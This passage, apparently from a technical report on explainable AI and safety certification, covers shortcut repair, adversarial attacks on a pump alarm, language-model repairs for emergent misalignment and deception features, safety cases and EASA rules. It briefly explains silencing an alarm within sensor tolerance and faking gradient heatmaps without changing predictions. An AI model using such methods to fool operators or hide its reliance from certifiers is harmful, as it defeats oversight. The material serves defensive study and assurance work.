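In a simpler experiment with small coloured images, the researchers had to mark about 1,000 of them, or 5%, to make the model switch to another rule. When they put marked images in every training batch, 50 were enough. They also described a method that needs no marked images. They train a model, train another with a penalty for relying on whatever the first relied on most, and repeat. An expert then chooses among models that are accurate for different reasons. On the digits, the second model already ignored the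 patches.

### Getting the marks from experts

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) introduced explanatory interactive learning, which collects an expert's feedback during training. The software picks a case and shows the expert the model's prediction and explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the expert corrects it. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the expert marks the parts that should not have counted. The model then trains again.

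The marks can go directly into the loss as the values of $A_{nd}$. They can also be used to generate counterexamples, which work with any kind of model. When an engineer marks humidity as irrelevant to an alarm, the software makes several copies of that record with different humidity readings and the same label, so that humidity no longer predicts the label across the copies.

Schramowski and colleagues tried the approach on clothing images with telltale patches, on photographs of animals and buses, and on a real problem in plant science. Their networks had learned to detect a disease in discs cut from sugar beet leaves, but relied largely on the nutrient gel under the discs. A biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, so the marks covered everything outside the leaf.

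| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, patches random | 48% | 85% |
| Leaves, gel visible | 99% | 95% |
| Leaves, background replaced by its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Leaves, background replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |
| Leaves in ordinary colour photographs, gel visible | 89% | 87% |
| Photographs with a source tag on horses | 78% | 73% |

Accuracy fell wherever the shortcut was still available, as expected of a model that has stopped using it. A buyer who looked only at the ordinary test would have preferred the faulty model. The other leaf results use hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than colour photographs do. With ordinary colour photographs, no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background entirely. The researchers think the disease is harder to see in those images.

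One counterexample per clothing image raised accuracy to 82%, but the marks came from a simulated user that made no mistakes. In the leaf study, one rule covered every image. Neither experiment tested how well the method works when busy engineers mark alarms one at a time and disagree. Schramowski and colleagues also point out that the method depends on faithful explanations, since an expert can only correct a reason that the software displays.

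### Attacks and gradients

A gradient also tells an attacker which way to push each input. Suppose all 30 pump readings affect the log odds of failure by 0.2 per standard deviation, and someone can shift every reading by 0.1 standard deviations, too little for an operator to notice. If $g_i$ is the gradient for reading $i$ and $\varepsilon$ the largest shift, the greatest possible change is approximately

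$$\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|=0.1\times30\times0.2=0.6$$

The attack lowers the failure probability from 0.60 to 0.45, which silences the alarm. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the log odds by only about 0.11. A model can therefore be robust to sensor noise and still be easy to attack.

The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, the software searches for the small change to the input that would most increase the model's error, then trains the model on the altered input. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that the gradients of an ordinary network look like noise when drawn as an image, while those of an adversarially trained network follow edges and other features that matter to people.

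Their explanation is that people ignore tiny changes to pixels, and adversarial training forces a model to ignore them too. The patterns it can still use are more often ones that people also see. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to the input, so the effect may come from robustness in general rather than from one training method. However, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that most of the evidence comes from researchers looking at pictures.

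This robustness can cost accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved it for an artificial task with one input that is right 95% of the time and many weak inputs that are almost perfect in combination. An attacker can reverse all the weak inputs with small changes. If $p$ is the reliability of the strong input, any model with an ordinary accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

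$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$, a model that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. A model that uses only the strong input is 95% accurate in both cases. Real data may not behave this way, and with few training examples, adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy on ordinary inputs.

If steep gradients make a model easier to attack, flattening them should make it more robust. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised the gradient of the prediction error with respect to every input, without using expert annotations. On images of digits and letters, the resulting networks resisted attacks designed for other models much better than undefended networks did, but they were still vulnerable to attacks designed for them. A gradient describes the model only very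 close to an input, and a slightly larger change to the input can reach a region where the gradient is quite different.

The penalty has since worked on a larger scale. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy under a standard set of attacks was about 52%, compared with 56% for adversarial training, and the penalty needed 60% as much computation.

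A developer still cannot infer robustness from a clear heatmap. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports experiments in which gradients matched human perception best at a moderate level of robustness and less well above or below it. Some explanation software also smooths the gradients before drawing them, and Ross and Doshi-Velez warn that this can hide real sensitivity to the background.

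A developer can also manipulate a gradient heatmap without changing any prediction, as Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 and *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) notes. A network turns its raw scores $s_k$ into probabilities by comparing them with one another, so adding the same function $g(x)$ to every score cancels out:

$$\frac{e^{s_k(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{s_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}}$$

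A heatmap made from the raw scores now includes the gradient of $g$, so it can show a neat outline of the pump even though the model is as easy to attack as before.

### Repairs inside language models

Text often has no single input to mark. A biography, for example, can reveal a person's gender through pronouns, first names and dozens of other words. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduces SHIFT, a repair that removes internal features instead. The researchers trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the training data gave it no way to separate gender from profession. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the internal features that influenced its answer, inspected each one, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession and set them to zero.

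This worked as well as choosing 55 features with the help of balanced data, which the repair itself did not use. A cheaper method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) handles the same task with fewer features and much less computing time. *SAEBench* (2025) scores such repairs by how much of the possible improvement they achieve:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{repaired}}-A_{\text{faulty}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{faulty}}}$$

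Here $A$ is accuracy on balanced data, and the ideal classifier is one trained on balanced data. If a repair raises accuracy from 62% to 85% and the ideal classifier reaches 93%, the score is 0.74.

A model that writes text is harder to repair than a classifier. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) can make it misbehave well beyond that task, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The researchers then steered the model as it answered by pushing its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. Two versions of this method lowered the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%, so more than half of the problem remained. Yet the steered model scored 79.4% and 74.6%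 on a separate honesty test, well above the 56.3% it had scored before the bad training. A developer who ran only the honesty test would therefore have missed the remaining misalignment.

Prevention during fine-tuning has had better results. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies a small set of internal features that control the misbehaviour and discourages the training from strengthening them. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at the task it was supposed to learn. The misbehaviour came back with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

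*Cyclic Ablation* (2025) reports a similar problem in an attempt to remove features linked to deception. After a few rounds of further training, the old list of features no longer matched the model, and blocking those features badly damaged its ability to predict text. A plant that relies on this kind of repair would have to redo it whenever the supplier retrains the model.

Preventative steering works the other way round. During fine-tuning, the software adds the unwanted trait to the model's internal activity $h$, as a direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$:

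$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

The developer adds a trait to the model during training and removes the addition before deployment. Because the trait is already present, training should change the weights less to produce it. In the tests in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), a strength of 5 worked better than 1. Steering against one trait could weaken other safeguards, so *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) sets out an audit that also measures compliance with unsafe requests, coherence and general knowledge at each strength.

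A plain instruction can do a similar job. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on a plant's maintenance logs, whose writers blamed the sensor whenever they were unsure. The developer adds "When unsure, blame the sensor" to every training example and leaves it out when the assistant goes into use. The model can then learn the habit as a response to the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that one added instruction reduces unwanted side effects of fine-tuning. Another 2025 paper with the same main title recommends the technique as simpler than steering because only the prompts change.

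The habit may remain, however. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that harmless prompts resembling the training instruction can bring the behaviour back, even when standard tests no longer detect it. An operator typing "not sure, could it be the sensor?" might trigger it. Deleting the bad log entries before training is more direct, if someone can identify them.

Simple baselines also beat sparse autoencoders at steering finished models in *AxBench* (2025), but a reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), reports that the autoencoders can beat the baselines. Because the question is unsettled, it makes sense for a developer to try an instruction or cleaner data first and to edit internal features only if that fails.

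### Accepting the repaired model

The plant should judge a repaired model by its outputs under difficult conditions. An explanation is especially poor evidence after a gradient penalty, because training has directly optimised the gradients that a heatmap displays. The attribution for humidity can drop to zero while the model relies on the same shortcut through casing temperature.

An acceptance test for the pump alarm might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

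| Condition | Inputs | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | New records from the plant, including 100 failures | Catches at most 2 fewer failures than the old model, at the same false-alarm rate |
| Shortcut altered | 200 quiet pumps, with humidity raised to the level of the damp room | At most 4 alarms |
| Shifted | 100 failures at another plant, where the pump rooms are dry | Catches at least 80 |
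| Degraded | The same 100 failures, with one sensor missing, frozen or drifting | Catches at least 75 |
| Attacked | The same 100 failures, with all readings changed within sensor tolerance to silence the alarm | Catches at least 70 |

The ordinary test allows 2 failures because a model that gives up a shortcut usually loses some accuracy where the shortcut works. If no more than 4 of the 200 quiet pumps set off an alarm, the plant can be 95% confident that the true alarm rate is below 5%. That test can't detect whether the model relies on a substitute for humidity, such as casing temperature, so the other plant's pumps matter more. If the model catches 80 of their 100 failures, the plant can be 95% confident that the true detection rate is at least about 72%.

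Models need separate tests for degraded and attacked inputs. A frozen sensor can produce errors much larger than the small changes used in adversarial training, while an attack can succeed without making any reading look unusual.

The attack test needs more than one method of attack. In Ross and Doshi-Velez's study of a defence called distillation, the gradients of some networks had shrunk to zero. These networks seemed completely protected because the attack software had no direction to follow and left the images unchanged, but attacks borrowed from another model worked as well as ever. The tester should therefore attack each pump record using the repaired model's own gradients, then a different model's gradients, and finally trial and error without gradients. The tester should count an alarm as caught only if it survives all three attacks.

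To test a language model, the plant can use misspelt or incomplete logs in place of the sensor faults, and prompts designed to bring back the old behaviour in place of the attacks. In either case, the developer must not see the test records while choosing between versions of the repair. If the model fails and is repaired again, the plant needs new records for the next test.

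## Explanations as evidence in a safety case

An explanation can help a developer find and fix a fault, but a safety authority must judge the whole system. In many safety-critical industries, the developer presents its evidence to the authority as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for the conditions in which it will be used.

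A safety case begins with a claim, which the developer divides into smaller claims until there is evidence for each one. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claims. The developer also has to state the context and the assumptions because, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, the argument holds only where they do. Part of a safety case for the pumps might look like this (the figures are invented):

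| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 failing bearings will overheat without the pump stopping |
| Context | Indoor water pumps of two makes |
| Argument | The alarm warns operators of most failing bearings, and a thermal cut-out (a simple heat-operated switch) stops the pump if a bearing overheats anyway |
| Evidence | Tests of the alarm on past failures; bench tests of the cut-out |
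| Assumption | The alarm and the cut-out do not fail for the same reason |

*Safety cases for frontier AI* reports the criticism that safety cases create a false sense of assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write or review. There is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

### When data replaces the specification

In conventional software, an inspector can trace a written requirement to the code that implements it. If a pump must stop at 95 °C, some line of code compares the temperature with 95. According to *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), traceability also lets engineers work back from an error to its root cause. A trained model has no line of code that implements such a requirement, because developers replace much of the detailed specification with examples.

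Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and the requirements they manage to write down. Developers often rely on the data to fill this gap, which works badly for accidents because they are rare in the data.

Machine learning also undermines two assumptions behind conventional testing, as an expert told Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*. Testers usually assume that a result for one input holds for similar inputs, and that competent programmers don't make errors that look random. With a trained model, it is hard to know which inputs count as similar, and nobody programmed its decisions.

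AMLAS, a method from the University of York, restores part of the trail by linking each hazard to requirements for the model and its data. Paterson and colleagues illustrate its six stages with a detector for stop signs:

| Stage | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| Scope | Detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, with false detections in under 1% of frames |
| Model requirements | Score at least 0.90 on a combined measure of finding and locating signs, including in rain, fog and glare |
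| Data | Remove German signs that UK roads don't have; add artificial images of heavy rain |
| Learning | Record each design choice; pick a model that balances missed signs against false detections |
| Verification | Test on separate, deliberately difficult images; find how much fog brings the score below 0.90 |
| Deployment | Repeat the tests on the car's own hardware, where a compressed model may do worse; monitor it in use |

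Hawkins and colleagues' process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. They always require evidence of performance and robustness, but explanations are optional because they treat interpretability as a "soft constraint", which belongs in the safety requirements only if the developer can link it to a safety outcome.

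Carmakers also work with three ISO documents. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken circuit. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but can't cope with a situation, such as a camera facing low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both approaches to machine learning. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out a gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which relies on someone having already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles.

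### Explanations beside the other evidence

Each kind of evidence covers a different part of the claim about the pumps:

| Evidence | What it might show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical testing | The alarm catches at least 72% of failures like those in the test | Says little about very rare failures or new conditions |
| Formal verification | No change within sensor tolerance can silence a given alarm | Covers only small changes to chosen cases; too slow for many large networks |
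| Runtime monitoring | The readings are still within the range that the tests covered | Needs a safe response when they are not |
| Redundancy | The cut-out stops the pump when the alarm fails | One cause can disable both |
| Explanation | The alarm depends on vibration and bearing temperature | May be unfaithful; gives no error rate |

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set. For the stop-sign detector, it could prove that fog below a certain level doesn't change the classification of any image in the verification set. The proof doesn't cover other images, and its relevance to real fog depends on how accurately the mathematics describes fog.

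Monitoring can reveal hazards that the developer missed. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that had a safety case based on AMLAS. A new hazard emerged in use, when the system correctly detected cancer but did not mark all the affected tissue. This led to a review of the original hazard analysis.

Explanations are most useful in a root-cause argument, a term from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). The developer describes a failure, tests competing hypotheses about its cause, removes the cause and checks that the failure has gone. Repairing the pump model's reliance on room humidity would fit this pattern. Attributions provide the hypothesis, and most of the evidence comes from tests, run before and after the repair, that change only the humidity reading.

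*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about a system that advises clinicians on when to take patients off a ventilator. Explanations were useful evidence for the system's safety case but were not enough to establish safety.

A developer can easily count the same evidence twice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling pieces of evidence without considering whether they share a weakness. Shapley values and deletion tests, for example, can both mislead if the altered inputs are unrealistic.

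### What certification experts expect

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in explainable AI and certification between January and March 2024. The experts had used explanations successfully to find errors in models, check during development that a model made sense, and understand data better. Other projects had failed because the intended readers couldn't understand the explanations, domain experts had no time for them, or nobody could verify the correlations the explanations revealed.

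The experts fell into two groups on certification. Some expected explanations to matter little, because regulators can set performance thresholds instead and because explanations of complex systems are either unreliable or too intricate to help. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a tool that finds defects should be part of it. But even they saw explanations as a small part of the evidence, alongside testing, formal verification and human inspection. Almost all the experts doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability, at least without user studies.

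Two of the experts raised the more basic problem that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but have no process for checking whether the evidence is correct. A heatmap can be false without the manufacturer knowing. Either manufacturers will have to guarantee that their explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues think is hardly possible at present, or certifiers will have to learn how the software produces them. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) had already noted a lack of concrete methods for proving an explanation correct.

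According to Fresz and colleagues, ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data rather than artefacts. A developer can make that analysis a pass-or-fail test, which a supplier could pass with a convincing but false heatmap. Submitting the results of faithfulness tests with each explanation would help the certifier check whether it reflects what the model actually relied on.

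The study shows why people who know the methods well still disagree about their value. But the interviewees came from the researchers' own networks and all worked on related topics, so the study can't show how common either view is among certifiers.

### Matching the explanation to the standard

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be the wrong kind of evidence. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), all at NVIDIA, offer a way to check this for self-driving cars. They searched AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 for passages that call for explanatory evidence, and from these derived 19 criteria across seven stages of a system's life.

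They then scored six methods against each criterion: SHAP, GradCAM heatmaps, counterfactual explanations, the written reasons that some driving models produce with each action, structural causal models and causal tracing. The last two are causal methods. A structural causal model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, plus equations for calculating what would happen if someone changed a cause. Causal tracing also looks for paths from cause to effect. A method gets 2 points if its type of output can fully meet the criterion, 1 if it can partly meet it and 0 if it can't. The scores don't reflect whether the output is accurate.

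The criteria for identifying hazards show why the type of output matters. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain in which a triggering condition exposes a weakness in the AI system, which leads to an error that can spread through the rest of the system. At the pump plant, one such chain might be:

*damaged cable → temperature reading stuck at normal → predicted probability too low → no alarm → bearing overheats*

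For the missed alarm, SHAP might rank vibration first and temperature second. The ranking doesn't show what was wrong with the temperature reading or what happened after the model produced its output. The ranking could be the same if a fan had been cooling the sensor, but the engineer would then need to move the fan instead of replacing the cable. More accurate Shapley values wouldn't help, because the result would still be a list of inputs with no causal links between them.

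The hazard-identification stage has four criteria:

- a directed chain from cause to effect
- a figure for the size of the effect
- a way of ruling out other factors that vary along with the suspected cause
- a list of the conditions that can trigger the hazard

A structural causal model scores 2 on each, for a total of 8. The best of the other methods, the counterfactual explanation, scores 3. It gets one point for the chain because it shows only one path at a time. The researchers express the gap as a share of the maximum score:

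$$\Delta=\frac{\text{best causal score}-\text{best non-causal score}}{2\times\text{number of criteria}}=\frac{8-3}{8}=62.5\%$$

If the gap is at least 30%, they conclude that the stage requires a causal method. Three of the seven stages meet this threshold:

| Stage | Criteria | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 4 | Causal methods lead by 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | Tie; SHAP is suitable |
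| Data management | 3 | Causal methods lead by 50% |
| Model development | 1 | Written reasons score highest |
| Verification | 2 | Tie; SHAP and GradCAM are suitable |
| Runtime monitoring | 3 | Tie between a causal model and written reasons |
| Incident investigation | 4 | Causal methods lead by 50% |

The structural causal model failed none of the 19 criteria, while SHAP failed 9 and GradCAM failed 14. Yet SHAP was the most common method in a review of 84 papers on explanation in self-driving cars. Neither that review nor another survey the researchers consulted reported any use of structural causal models.

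### What the rubric depends on

These results depend on what the standards mean by a cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes between association (what tends to occur together), intervention (what happens if someone changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). Priyadershi and colleagues interpret the standards as requiring evidence about interventions, and they class SHAP as providing only associations.

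The difference can change which hazards an engineer records. Suppose a car misses 10% of stop signs in the dark and 2% in daylight, whether or not there is fog. The test drives include 100 in fog, 80 of them in the dark, and 100 in clear weather, 20 of them in the dark:

| Weather | Missed signs in the tests | Missed signs if half of all drives were in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 8.4% | 6% |
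| Clear | 3.6% | 6% |

Adding fog to a drive would not change the error rate, even though fog appears to more than double it. An engineer who relied on the association would record fog as the trigger and might overlook darkness.

The standards could also be read as requiring only a well-reasoned account of how a failure arises, which engineers could write using counterfactual explanations and ordinary tests. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations would produce criteria that favour causal methods less. The requirement for a directed path also nearly describes a causal graph, so a causal graph meets it even if every arrow is wrong.

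Calling SHAP purely associational is also debatable, because common versions intervene on the model by changing its inputs directly. They still provide no information about the damaged cable, since the cable is not one of the inputs.

The researchers tested how sensitive the verdicts were to the scores. When they lowered any single score by one point, all three stages stayed above the threshold, with hazard identification falling to 50%. They did not vary the wording of the criteria, and they assigned all the scores themselves. They plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring.

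They also tried three of the methods on a driving model, using 1,996 real video clips and versions of them with seven kinds of disturbance. At the strict statistical threshold used for the main results, the fitted causal graph linked only brightness, darkness and random noise to changes in the car's path. The looser, standard threshold added fog, but neither threshold produced a link for rain, motion blur or a blocked sensor. A simple comparison of the model's behaviour on clean and disturbed clips showed effects for all seven.

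Priyadershi and colleagues themselves added the disturbances to the clips, so that comparison is close to a controlled experiment, although they treat it as a useful screening method that provides only associations. It can show that rain affects the car's path, but not the steps in between. Engineers who can run such an experiment don't need a fitted graph to find out which disturbances matter.

None of the three methods was good at diagnosis. In one case, as the car approached a stop signal, excessive brightness moved its predicted path by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, the causal model identified a symptom instead of the cause, and the written reasons did not change. A system that tried to infer the disturbance from its effects was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the most common disturbance (30.8%).

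The rubric is therefore most useful for ruling out unsuitable evidence. At the pump plant, engineers could draw the chain from the damaged cable to the overheated bearing themselves and test each link. For example, they could hold the temperature reading constant in recorded data and count how many alarms disappear.

### Is testing enough?

Some researchers doubt that certification needs explanations at all. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) stresses that a model can meet its other goals without being explainable, and that the benefits of explanation are still unproven. One of Fresz's interviewees, who had a background in neuroscience, argued that when people justify a quick decision afterwards, the justification may not be the real reason, so demanding the real reason from AI sets a stricter standard. Another interviewee thought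 that certifiers might have to approve a system simply because they expect it to cause fewer injuries.

Vinuesa and colleagues want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", by which they mean performance tests combined with explanations. They concede that a perfect model would not need explaining but consider such a model utopian. They worry most about rare, severe failures, which models tend to handle badly because the data contain few examples of them.

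A short calculation shows how serious this problem is. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs

$$(1-p)^n\le0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

Suppose the plant has 50 bearing failures a year and wants to limit how often the alarm misses one:

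| Miss rate to rule out | Failures caught without a miss | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 60 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 600 years |

If the model misses one failure, the number of failures needed to support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700. Retraining the model starts the count again, unless the plant can run the new version on stored records that the developer has not used. Simulation can supply any number of trials, but these only show how the model handles simulated failures. The difficult cases that AMLAS recommends for verification are good for finding faults, but they can't be used to estimate the model's failure rate in ordinary use because they aren't a random sample.

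Explanations don't make up for the lack of observed failures either, because the plant would need examples of one-in-10,000 failures to test whether an explanation method reveals their cause. But explanations can show that a test is measuring the wrong thing. Testing the COVID-19 models on more images from the same sources would only have increased confidence in them, even though they relied on markers in the X-rays.

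Redundancy is a more direct way to reduce testing. Hawkins and colleagues note that a backup without machine learning can lower the demands on the model. Suppose tests show that the pump alarm misses at most 28% of failing bearings, and that operators act on every alarm. To meet the target of 1 in 10,000, the cut-out can fail at most 1 time in 2,800. Showing this takes about 8,400 trials without a failure, which a technician with a heater could run on a test bench. Because each of the two results has 95% confidence, the combined result has at least 90% confidence.

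The calculation assumes that the alarm and the cut-out fail independently. An explanation can provide evidence about this assumption that neither set of tests does. In the original pump alarm, the predicted probability was 0.60 with the vibration and temperature readings but 0.30 with vibration alone, so a temperature reading stuck at normal would have kept the alarm from sounding. If an electronic cut-out used the same sensor, that one fault could disable both. If the sensor were stuck in 1 in 500 bearing failures, there could be 20 times as many unprotected failures as the target allows, so the cut-out needs its own sensor.

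## What aviation and medical regulators ask for

A safety authority has to decide how much explanation to ask for before it reviews a safety case. The European aviation regulator, EASA, bases that decision on how much harm a failure could do and how much authority the AI system has. In the 2024 issue of its concept paper, EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

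### Levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how they share authority with the end user, the person who works with the system. The pump examples are invented.

| Level | Who decides and acts | A pump system at this level | Explanation the end user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The AI gathers or analyses information; the person decides | Shows each pump's risk of failure on a dashboard | Nothing beyond the existing rules for displays |
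| 1B | The AI helps the person choose what to do | Sounds an alarm, and the operator calls maintenance or dismisses it | Enough to decide whether to use the output |
| 2A | The AI acts; the person can check every decision and stop every action | Stops a pump, unless the operator cancels | Feedback on what the AI has decided or done |
| 2B | The AI makes some decisions itself; the person monitors it and can stop every action | Shifts work between pumps and discusses the plan with the operator | Enough to negotiate towards a shared goal |
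| 3A | The AI decides and acts; the person can override it after an alert, when safety requires it | Runs an unattended station and alerts a remote operator | Enough to decide whether to override |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts without supervision | Runs a station that nobody monitors | None, because there is no end user |

A summary that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators adds a Level 0 for systems that process information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision.

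The company seeking approval has to classify a system by the highest level it can reach, and choose the higher level if in doubt. Adding an automatic stop to the pump alarm therefore moves the alarm from Level 1B to Level 2A, even for plants that rarely use the stop.

At higher levels, the explanation should probably also begin by describing the situation. An operator at Level 1B is already looking at the pump when the alarm sounds, but someone supervising several drones at Level 3A may get an alert about one they have not looked at for an hour. They have to find out what is happening before they can judge the AI's decision.

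At Level 3B, only the end user no longer needs explanations. EASA expects engineers, certification staff and accident investigators to need them at every level, with the amount of detail depending mainly on how critical the system is. Investigators may need more detail at Level 3B, since no crew can describe what the system did.

A system's level of authority is a poor guide to the harm it could cause. One of EASA's worked examples is a camera system that guides pilots towards a runway. It only displays information, so it is Level 1A, but it can contribute to failures that aviation rules class as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic. EASA therefore also adjusts its requirements to the system's criticality. At first, it intends to refuse machine-learning components at the two highest levels of criticality and to accept unsupervised learning (training without labelled examples) only at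 a low level.

### Learning assurance comes first

EASA asks for learning assurance because engineers can't trace requirements into a trained model as they can into ordinary code. Learning assurance means the planned steps that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model works well enough on new data and in difficult conditions.

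EASA treats learning assurance as a precondition of explainability because it considers explainability impractical without confidence in the model's performance. Suppose, for example, that the pump alarm misses half of all failures. Even a faithful message that vibration set off today's alarm would not alert the operator to those missed failures, because the system only explains the alarms it raises.

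Learning assurance also depends on explanation methods, because EASA expects them to support it, for example by revealing bias in a trained model. In practice, developers will go back and forth between the two. The precondition matters most at approval, when a company can't offer explanations in place of performance tests.

The runway system shows what learning assurance involves. The company Daedalean developed it for small aircraft landing in daylight and good visibility. A camera on the nose films the view ahead, and a neural network finds the runway and its four corners. Conventional software then uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's position and displays how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path.

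Daedalean's team split its images by runway, so that the network could not do well in tests just by recognising runways it had trained on. Separate groups prepared the training data and the test data, and nobody labelled the test images until the test phase. The team also retrained the network on different subsets of the data to check that its performance did not depend on a small part of the data. This was a research exercise rather than an approval. The flight tests used uncertified hardware, and the project did not produce the full requirements a real application would need.

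### Objectives for engineers, investigators and crews

Eleven of EASA's explainability objectives cover matters other than the content and form of the explanations shown to end users. EASA's published example addresses three of them by name (EXP-03, EXP-09 and EXP-19). Most of the other entries in the last column follow from the example's description of the system, but those for EXP-01, EXP-02 and EXP-18 are illustrations.

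| Objective | What the company should do | In the runway system |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people other than end users who need explanations, with their roles and expertise | Developers, certification staff, accident investigators |
| EXP-02 | Characterise what each group needs | Developers need to know whether the network relies on anything besides the runway |
| EXP-03 | Document the explanation methods that meet those needs | Heatmaps of the camera images |
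| EXP-04 | Provide a level of confidence for the output | An estimate of uncertainty with every output |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the operational domain | A detector for images unlike the training data |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits | A comparison with satellite positioning or a radio landing aid |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays within its limits | A threshold for too much uncertainty |
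| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring | A log of every warning |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve it | Inputs, outputs and the readings of other sensors |
| EXP-18 | Give users procedures for handling the monitor's warnings | Ignore the display, and land by eye or abort the landing |
| EXP-19 | Tell users about unsafe operating conditions in time to act | The guidance switches off |

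Under EXP-02, explanations should at least help developers to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias and confirm that there is no unintended behaviour. The heatmaps of the runway images were meant to show whether the network used unusual runway markings or nearby objects. Heatmaps can reveal such a fault but can't confirm that there are none. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, they often failed to expose shortcuts that nobody suspected.

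The pilot's display gives a better kind of explanation by showing a close-up of the runway with the corners the network has found, which the pilot can compare with the real ones. The system calculates its guidance from these same corners, so they certainly contribute to the result. EASA calls this a powerful explanation of the output's quality.

It works only for errors that a pilot can see. A runway of width $W$ at distance $d$ appears $w=fW/d$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the network misjudges that width by a small amount $\delta w$, the error in the distance is approximately

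$$\delta d\approx\frac{d^2}{fW}\,\delta w$$

Suppose the runway is 30 metres wide and $f$ is 4,000. At 500 metres, an error of one pixel changes the calculated distance by about 2 metres. At 2,000 metres, the same error changes it by about 33 metres. Few pilots would notice an error of one pixel on a small display. The real system's errors would differ because it uses all four corners and smooths its results over time. The explanation is still least informative when the runway is far away.

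**Confidence and monitoring.** EXP-05 covers both the range and the distribution of the inputs. A range check catches a bearing temperature of 300 °C but misses a violently shaking pump with a cold bearing if each reading is normal for some pump, so the monitor also has to detect unusual combinations. It should also detect gradual drift, such as a whole season of higher temperatures.

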